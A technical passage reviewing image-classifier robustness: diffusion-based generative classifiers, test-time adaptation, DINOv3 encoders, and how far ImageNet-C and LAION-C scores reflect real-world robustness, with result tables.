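"Bus" has the lowest average error, so the classifier picks it. Raising $e$ to minus each average and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 47% for "bus", 35% for "truck" and 17% for "dog".

The errors vary much more between noise samples than between labels. If the classifier had tested "bus" only with samples 2 and 4, and "truck" only with samples 1 and 3, the average errors would have been 5.6 and 2.85, and it would have picked "truck". Using the same samples for every label prevents this mistake and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

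The method is still far slower than an ordinary classifier, which processes each image once. With 250 noise samples for each of 1,000 labels, it needs 250,000 passes through the diffusion model per image. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues save time by eliminating unlikely labels early. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, they test every breed 25 times, then test only the best five another 225 times each, which takes 2,050 passes instead of 9,250.

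Even with this shortcut, Stable Diffusion takes about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 119 years to classify the 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C. Classifying a sample of 1,000 photographs in all 75 corrupted versions would still take more than two years.

### Shape bias and comparison with people

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) provide the best-known evidence that generative classifiers resist distortion. They turned three image generators into classifiers: the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Parti, which generates an image as a sequence of codes.

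The evaluation used 17 test sets from an earlier project that compared models with people. Five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, images in the style of paintings, and images with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation. For comparison, 90 people had classified these images in a total of 85,120 laboratory trials.

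Some of these distortions resemble those in ImageNet-C, but the results can't be converted into an mCE because the images are different and the task has only 16 broad categories, such as "car" and "bottle".

Besides accuracy, the table includes shape bias and error consistency. Shape bias is measured on the images whose shape and texture conflict. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Error consistency measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same images. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

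| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on distorted images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k pretraining | 42 | 73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |

People have an average shape bias of 96%, so all three generators are close to human behaviour on this measure. Imagen's mistakes also match people's better than any other model's do in the study. But ViT-22B, a discriminative ViT with 22 billion parameters, is 9 points more accurate than Imagen, and even the ViT-L is slightly more accurate. Among the 58 models ranked by accuracy, Imagen comes sixth and Stable Diffusion tenth.

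The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in size, resolution and data. Imagen processed images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which may have lowered its accuracy, but the generators had much more training data than most of the discriminative models.

To test whether the noise in diffusion training could explain the shape bias, they also trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise added. This raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and adding noise at test time as well raised it to 78%. The ResNet-50 was still an ordinary discriminative classifier, so a model can acquire much of this bias without learning to generate images.

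The same experiment is evidence against treating shape bias as a measure of robustness. Training with noise raised accuracy on the distorted images by only one point, to 57%, and adding noise at test time as well reduced it to 43%.

Generative classifiers look most useful as an alternative to ViTs on blurred images, because blur is the ViTs' most consistent weakness. Imagen was about as accurate as people on blurred images, but much less accurate than people on images that keep only fine detail. All three generators had difficulty with rotated objects.

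### Favourable and unfavourable tests since 2025

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that the training objective makes generative classifiers more robust. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men. A discriminative classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore lower its loss by relying partly on gender, and may then fail on blond men. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it can't stop learning once it finds such a shortcut.

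The comparison used four image datasets and one text dataset, and every model was trained from scratch so that extra pretraining data couldn't explain the results. The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, it had 79.4% accuracy on the most difficult group, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. On tissue images from a hospital not included in training, it scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. On CelebA, it led by only half a percentage point.

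The discriminative image models were all ResNets, so the results don't show that generative classifiers are better than a well-trained ViT. They also come from tests of misleading clues and new settings, not noise or blur. Li, Kumar and Pathak warn that earlier results on corrupted images could be due to extra pretraining data or to the noise in diffusion training.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) found the opposite when it gradually increased snow and cartoon style in images. A diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet lost an average of 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7 for a supervised ViT and 5 for one pretrained with MAE. The gap grew as the changes became stronger. Because of the computation required, the test covered only about 12,000 images and two kinds of change, but it compared the classifier directly with ViTs, which the 2025 study of shortcuts did not.

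*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a visual autoregressive model, which generates an image by predicting successive parts of its code, and concluded that the robustness of diffusion classifiers doesn't carry over to this model. A diffusion classifier beat all but one of the discriminative models on ImageNet-Sketch, but discriminative models did better overall on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-R and two other test sets.

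The result was more favourable in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), which tested a diffusion classifier on photographs of faces with added Gaussian noise and blur. The classifier was less accurate than the best discriminative methods on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its best version overtook all of them when noise reached level 20 (of a maximum 50) or blur reached level 5 (of a maximum 15).

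If the same happened on ImageNet-C, a generative classifier could do worse than the baselines at severities 1 and 2 and better at severity 5, yet have an unremarkable average. Error at each severity would therefore be more informative than a single mCE. None of these tests used ImageNet-C, so they provide no score to compare with DAT's mCE of 44.65 for a ViT-B/16.

### Combining a diffusion model with a classifier

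A diffusion model can also help a discriminative classifier instead of replacing it. *Diffusion-TTA* (Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses one to adjust a classifier at test time.

The classifier predicts a probability for every label. The method uses these probabilities to blend the labels' descriptions into a single input for the diffusion model, which predicts the noise in a noisy copy of the test image. If the prediction is poor, gradient descent changes the classifier's weights so that its probabilities describe the image better. The method doesn't need the image's correct label or a separate denoising test for each of the 1,000 classes.

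Prabhudesai and colleagues report significant improvements on ImageNet-C for several architectures. They adapted classifiers pretrained on ImageNet to the unlabelled corrupted images, keeping the weight changes from one image to the next. The adapted classifiers have therefore learned from the test corruptions, unlike a DAT model, whose weights stay fixed during the test.

*DiffAug* (2023) adds noise to each training image, removes it with a diffusion model, and trains the classifier on the result. This resembles DAT's use of VQGAN but doesn't involve an adversarial attack. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points for blur, 2.5 for noise, 1.0 for weather and 0.8 for digital corruptions. The results don't give an mCE because they cover only one severity, but the larger gain on blur makes the method worth testing on a ViT baseline.

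### Self-learning on the test images

In 2021, EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, reached an mCE of about 22, lower than the 31.40 that the DAT ViT-Huge reached a year later. The leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* ranks both together, but EfficientNet-L2 had also adapted to the unlabelled test images.

It used robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), a form of self-learning. The network predicts a label for each corrupted image, treats that label as correct and updates its weights. Many predictions are wrong, so RPL uses a loss that limits the influence of doubtful ones. After many updates, the network fits the particular corruption better, although it is never given the correct labels.

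A simpler method adapts only the batch normalization statistics. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean training images, but fog changes these to 3 and 1. A foggy image with a value of 4 is above average for fog, but the network would rescale that value to −0.5 with the old statistics, as if it were below average, and to 1 with statistics from the foggy images. This method doesn't apply to an ordinary ViT, which has no batch normalization, but self-learning can work with either architecture.

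The leaderboard entries for ResNet-50 show how much access to the test images can matter.

| ResNet-50, standard training | mCE |
|---|---:|
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| New batch statistics, from 8 images | 65.0 |
| New batch statistics, full adaptation | 62.2 |
| Self-learning with RPL | 50.5 |

Self-learning lowers the mCE by 26.2 points, while DAT lowers it by 2.5 for the same network. These reductions are not directly comparable because the two methods solve different problems. DAT prepares a classifier for unseen corruptions. Self-learning is useful when many unlabelled images from the new conditions are available, as with a fixed camera during a week of fog. It would be harder to use if each image had a different corruption or if the system had to be accurate from the first image.

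The leaderboard has no entry for EfficientNet-L2 without adaptation, so it doesn't show how much of that model's score of 22 comes from the network and how much from self-learning. Readers who take the "Augmentations" column heading literally would also group the entries wrongly. The column probably marks extra data, since it contains "No" for AugMix, which is an augmentation method, but "Yes" for many models with extra pretraining data.

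### DINOv2, DINOv3 and other new encoders

DINOv2, from 2023, is an image encoder, a network that turns images into features for other tasks. Like the earlier DINO, it learns from unlabelled images. To test it on ImageNet-C, researchers freeze the encoder and train only a linear layer that converts its features into 1,000 class scores. The model does not adapt to the test images. The largest version, ViT-g/14, has an mCE of 28.2 on the leaderboard, 3.2 points better than the DAT ViT-Huge.

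*DINOv3* (2025) introduced its successor and compared nine encoders using the same kind of linear layer.

| Encoder | Main training signal | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv3, 7B/16 | Images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore, G/14 | Images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2, g/14 | Images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5, g/14 | Imitation of other encoders | 88.0 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2, 3B/14 | Images and text | 87.9 | 29.5 |
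| SigLIP 2, g/16 | Images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO, 7B/14 | Images alone | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18B/14 | Images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca, g/14 | Images alone | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv3's 19.6 is better than the self-learning score of 22, and DINOv3 achieved it without adapting to the corrupted images. DAT's 31.40 is no longer close to the best result, but it is still similar to the scores of some much larger encoders. That comparison is approximate because the test setups differ.

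Clean accuracy doesn't predict the mCE ranking well. SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is 10.4 points worse. Model size doesn't explain the ranking either, because Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and EVA-CLIP has more than twice as many. The training data and method must matter a great deal, but the table doesn't separate their effects. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images, which may include some with natural blur or fog.

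DINOv2 ViT-g/14 has an mCE of 28.2 on the leaderboard but 24.1 in this table. The later test used images of 448 by 448 pixels and a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that reduce artefacts in its features. Either could have contributed to the 4.1-point difference, which is larger than DAT's gain on a ViT-Huge. DINOv3's mCE is 8.6 points below DINOv2's leaderboard score, but only 4.5 points below DINOv2's score on the same test.

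Most users can't run a model with almost 7 billion parameters on every image, so the smaller DINOv3 models would make more practical baselines. The DINOv3 paper compares them on ImageNet-R and other test sets, but not on ImageNet-C. According to *CanViT* (2026), only the largest DINOv3 model came with a ready-made ImageNet classification layer. Anyone who wants to test the ViT-B needs to train one first and report how.

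The frozen encoder also works well for detection. A detector with a frozen DINOv3 backbone scored 65.6 AP on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. On COCO, it slightly outscored four systems that fine-tuned their backbones. The detector was also trained on Objects365, a much larger detection dataset than COCO, so it can't be compared directly with ViTDet models trained only on COCO. Its COCO-O result is also not a substitute for a test on COCO-C.

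### Conditions for a fair comparison

The scores in the next table are all mCEs, but they answer different questions.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Extra images for the classifier | Adapts to test images | mCE |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| ResNet-50 with RPL | 25 | No | Yes | 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg and DAT | 86 | No | No | 44.65 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 86 | Yes | No | 42.7 |
| ViT-Huge with MAE and DAT | 632 | No | No | 31.40 |
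| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 1,100 | Yes | No | 28.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with RPL | 480 | Yes | Yes | 22 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | 6,716 | Yes | No | 19.6 |

#### Pretraining data and parameters

DINOv2's lead over DAT is much smaller when the models are the same size. The DINOv2 ViT-B/14 is only about 2 points ahead of the DAT ViT-B/16, even though it was trained on far more images and uses smaller patches. The gap between the DAT ViT-B/16 and DINOv3 is 25 points, but DINOv3 has 78 times as many parameters.

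Differences in model size and pretraining data also complicate older comparisons. Paul and Chen point out that their ViT-L/16 has a better mCE than a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, although those methods were designed for robustness. But the ViT has about 12 times as many parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) compares a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 that both label about 81% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet-C, the ViT scored 58.9% and the ResNet 52.0%. Clean accuracy can't explain this gap, but the models' different sizes and pretraining might.

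#### Resolution and computation

Comparing every model at the same input size can be unfair, because models work best at different sizes. In the DINOv3 tests, enlarging the input from 256 to 512 pixels reduced a supervised ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 45.0% to 33.0%, while the DINOv3 version of that network improved slightly, from 73.7% to 74.1%. A comparison at 512 pixels alone would therefore exaggerate DINOv3's advantage. The safest approach is to report each model at its intended resolution and, where possible, at a shared one.

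Larger inputs also take more computation. The DINOv3 paper estimates 47 billion operations per image for a ViT-B at 256 pixels and 14,515 billion for the 7B model at 512 pixels, about 309 times as many. A diffusion classifier needs many passes for each label, and test-time adaptation adds weight updates. A fair test should count all of this computation, since the same amount might support a larger discriminative model.

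#### The strength of the discriminative baseline

A mediocre result can look like a breakthrough when the ViT baseline is weak. For example, the leaderboard lists an mCE of 57.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a collection of random image edits. That is 20 points better than the plain ViT-B/16 but 3 points worse than the AugReg ViT-B/16. If the plain model were the only baseline, PRIME would appear to make a ResNet-50 far more robust than a ViT.

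Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier, which is generative, and several discriminative models, all trained only on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion classifier, 512 pixels | 79.1 | 66.7 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 11.9 | 32.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 20.8 | 39.9 |

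ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version of the validation set, and ObjectNet contains objects in unusual positions and settings. The diffusion classifier beats ViT-L/32 on all four tests, but ViT-L/32 is a weaker baseline than its size suggests because it uses coarse patches. The smaller ViT-B/16 beats the diffusion classifier on every test except ImageNet-A.

The diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A is well above what its clean accuracy would predict. However, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues note that ImageNet-A contains images that a discriminative ResNet-50 misclassified, which may favour a different kind of model. The classifier's only training augmentation was horizontal flips, so a stronger training recipe might improve it.

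The diffusion classifier's lead on ImageNet-A also depends on the baseline and resolution. Mao and colleagues report 30.15% for their DAT ViT-B/16, almost the same as the diffusion classifier's 30.2%. With 256-pixel images, the diffusion classifier scored 20.0% on ImageNet-A and scored below the ordinary ViT-B/16 on all four tests.

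## Deciding whether a good score shows robustness

A model can have a low mCE on ImageNet-C without being robust to corruption in general. It may have been trained on images edited to look like the test corruptions, or on web photographs that already contain noise, blur and compression. Even a genuine gain on simulated corruption may not carry over to photographs taken in difficult conditions.

### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

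Researchers usually follow the ImageNet-C protocol by removing the test corruptions from their augmentation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single kind of edit, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric edits, such as shifting the image sideways, still did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour edits did no better. The augmentation blended several edited copies of each image, and a blend of shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

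To measure this resemblance, they ran images through a trained network and recorded how an edit changed the features in its last hidden layer. If $f(a)$ is the average change that edit $a$ causes and $f(c)$ the average change that corruption $c$ causes, the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 edits from the augmentation method, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses only the closest edit because a few similar training examples seem to be enough for a network to handle a corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

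One study tested 512 augmentation methods, made from every combination of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a method's distance from the corruption and its error on that corruption was above 0.6, so closer methods generally had lower error. Some resemblances are hard to guess. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise, was close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels.

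#### Ten alternative corruptions

If resemblance explains part of a method's success, the method should do worse on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They chose these ten before looking at any augmentation method's results, and set the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C.

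The table gives average errors, not mCEs. The last column divides each method's improvement on the new corruptions by its improvement on ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the ten alternatives (%) | Improvement that remains (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Repainted images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
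| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

Every method lost part of its improvement. Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its improvement, while AugMix kept more than half. The percentages for ANT and the two DeepAugment models are approximate because other teams trained those models with different settings.

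The ten alternative corruptions are also a small sample. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one kind of wave pattern by 31 percentage points, but on one kind of sparkle by only about 2. If two of the ten had been left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than standard training.

These results also partly support the use of ImageNet-C. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is best on both sets of corruptions, although its ImageNet-C score exaggerated its improvement. Mintun and colleagues also found that a broad mixture of edits loses little by including irrelevant ones, so such a mixture could prepare a network for many unknown corruptions. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the alternative corruptions. One of them, a small ViT, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the alternatives.

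#### RandAugment and DAT

The overlap between RandAugment and ImageNet-C, which Mao, Qi and colleagues criticise, may make comparisons between ViTs and convolutional networks unfair. A standard ResNet-50 is trained without RandAugment, so some of a ViT's apparent advantage could come from training on image changes similar to ImageNet-C's corruptions.

The objection is weaker for the comparison between the AugReg ViT-B/16 and its DAT version, since both use the AugReg recipe. But DAT's training images could resemble some of the corruptions. Rebuilding an image from a codebook discards fine detail, as JPEG compression does, and DAT's second-largest gain on ResNet-50 was on JPEG compression. Resemblance can't easily explain the ViT's large gains on snow and contrast. Testing both ViTs on the ten alternative corruptions would show how much of DAT's improvement is general.

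### Corruptions in web-scale training data

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions when most were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Models trained on billions of web images may have already seen plenty of blurred, noisy and compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images and captions, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts.

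They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Moves blocks sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars |
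| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker |

The benchmark groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so that people can take the same test. It has 273 photographs for each broad class. Applying six distortions to each photograph at five strengths produces 131,040 images.

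Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also classified distorted images in a laboratory, in a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons.

#### Models compared with people

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained with AugReg. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large ViTs that were trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, using collections of 30 and 38 million images respectively.

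| Distortion | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA-G | EVA02-L | Average person | Best person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 42.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 17.6 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
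| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 71.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| **Average** | **19.9** | **47.1** | **67.5** | **66.8** | **47.0** | **55.2** |

Both EVA models have a higher average than the best person. GPT-4o is close at 54.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines the top results of different people.

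The models' lead comes from the last three distortions, on which EVA-G averages 77.2% and the best-performing people average 46.5%. On the first three (mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images), EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best-performing people average 64.0%.

A higher score on those three distortions doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognizes objects better. At the strongest level, stickers and geometric shapes hide more than 90% of the object on average. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use what remains of the background, so some visible sea might be enough for a model to answer "boat". The checkerboard may also suit ViTs, because on an image 224 pixels wide each square is 16 pixels across, the same size as a patch in a ViT-B/16. But a ViT-L with 14-pixel patches had the best checkerboard result, 98.6%, so alignment with the patches can't be the whole explanation.

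Training on web data did not guarantee a good score. The ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k, scored 47.1%, better than the 42.3% for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images. The ConvNeXt-B had higher clean accuracy, 87.6% compared with 85.5%.

#### Whether the distortions can be learned

Li and colleagues tested whether the six distortions are difficult because they destroy the information needed to recognise the object. They fine-tuned a ViT-Huge, pretrained on LAION-2B, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with these distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information for the task.

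Stickers are the main exception. The fine-tuned model reached 67.4% on them overall but only 14.3% at the strongest level, where random guessing would give about 6%. The size of the gains on stickers and geometric shapes is also uncertain because the published figures disagree. The main results give the original model 24.6% on stickers and 64.4% on geometric shapes, but a breakdown by strength gives averages of about 45% and 12%, respectively.

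#### Whether difficulty proves novelty

Li and colleagues treat the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as one sign that its distortions are less familiar to them than those of ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence because Li and colleagues set the difficulty themselves, adjusting the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance. Models can also fail on a familiar distortion if it is strong enough. Even a model trained on millions of blurred photographs could not classify one blurred to a uniform grey.

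The spread of scores is hard to interpret for the same reason. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C among nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, compared with about 10 on other robustness tests. But the four models with this pretraining in their main results all average between 36% and 57%, a range too narrow to produce such a spread. The 27-point figure probably mixes results at different distortion strengths, so it partly measures how much harder strong distortions are than mild ones.

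For their third piece of evidence, they compared the images directly. Using ViT-B features, they found a distance (FID) of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. This supports their claim, but FID also tends to grow as a distortion gets stronger. The comparison would be more convincing if they had matched the two benchmarks for difficulty, as Mintun and colleagues did with their alternatives.

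The fine-tuning experiment may be the best evidence of novelty. The jump from 51% to 94% on vertical lines means that the model still had much to learn about them after web training. Repeating the experiment with the ImageNet-C corruptions would show whether it had less to learn about those.

#### The case for still using ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models in fairly similar orders. Li and colleagues compared 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two rankings. Tau is 1 if two tests rank every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, 0.66 means that the tests rank 83% of pairs in the same order.

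Familiarity with a corruption can also be useful. For a blurry camera, it helps if the model has already trained on blurred photographs, and ImageNet-C measures how well it handles them. The score is misleading only as evidence about conditions absent from the model's training data. The objection also matters much less for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, because it has not learned from the wider web.

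### Simulated corruption and natural shifts

Two large studies from 2020 reached different conclusions about whether ImageNet-C scores predict performance on unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* covers 204 ImageNet models and argues that the scores are weak predictors. Like COCO-O, it uses effective robustness, which corrects for each model's clean accuracy. The correction matters because clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted ordinary models' results on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected version of the validation set.

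Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but training on these two did not make models substantially more robust to the new photographs in ImageNet-V2.

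ImageNet-V2 is a strange test of this question because its photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, are not foggy or blurred. There is little reason to expect a method that helps with fog to help with them. But the study reached similar conclusions with its other natural test sets, which include video frames and objects in unusual settings.

#### Real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a closer comparison using 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with. They found these by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". The table gives error rates in percent for some of their models and includes ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images, for comparison.

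| Model | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

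Across all ten models in the experiment, those with lower error on simulated blur generally had lower error on real blur, with a correlation of about 0.9. DeepAugment and AugMix together slightly raised the error on clean images but lowered the error on real blur by 7 percentage points, so better recognition in general can't explain the gain.

But the gain on simulated blur was 20 points, almost three times as large. Real blurry photographs probably differ from ImageNet in other ways that the augmentation doesn't address. ImageNet-C was therefore good for identifying the better models, but its scores overstated how much better they were. The experiment covers only blur, so it can't confirm that simulated snow or fog is equally informative.

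#### Shifts that augmentation doesn't address

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, but it rose to 56.7% on shopfronts in France. Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment prepares a network for a different style of building. AugMix lowered the error on French shopfronts by 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4.

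The clothing test gave a similar result. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 mAP under familiar conditions and 55.1 when the size, visibility or viewpoint of the clothes changed. AugMix raised the second score to 57.3, but also raised the first by a similar amount.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies conflict because robustness carries over when the real shift resembles the simulated one. ImageNet-C's simulated blur resembles real blur, but none of its corruptions resembles the shift to photos of French shopfronts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, which fits this explanation.

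Results from 2025 don't settle how far ImageNet-C can substitute for natural tests. DINOv3 did well on both ImageNet-C and COCO-O, but one model can't establish a general relationship, and its enormous training set could explain both results. Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C as a test of unexpected conditions, but their evidence for it is about how new and difficult its distortions are. LAION-C scores would need to be compared with results on real photographs before anyone could use them to predict performance there.

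### Checks for a robustness claim

A claim of robustness should come with a list of all the training data, including the data used to train any helper network, and of every augmentation and its strength. For the DAT ViT-B/16, the list should include both ImageNet and OpenImages, the dataset used to train its VQGAN. If a model was trained on undisclosed web images, its mCE can show that it handles blur or noise well, but not that it can handle corruptions it has never seen.

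The next check is whether the method also improves results on corruptions that were not used to design or tune it. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are suitable for tuning but make a poor final test, because Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15. Their ten alternatives are a more demanding test. The useful measure is the share of the improvement that remains on the new corruptions, and results for each corruption can show whether most of it comes from just one or two.

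A model can do well on several test sets that all cover the same kind of shift. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet all change texture and artistic style, so success on all three is weak evidence that a model will handle a new country or camera angle. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for ImageNet models. Anyone planning to use a model should also test it on labelled photographs from the place where it will operate. For a traffic camera, a few hundred pictures taken in real fog would be more informative than another synthetic benchmark.

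Finally, the baseline should have about the same clean accuracy as the new model, or the comparison should correct for the difference. Effective robustness makes this correction but, like relative mCE, it can give a worse model a better score. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, yet the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. A model trained with a useful method should be more accurate on the shifted images than both the original model and the usual trend for its clean accuracy would predict.
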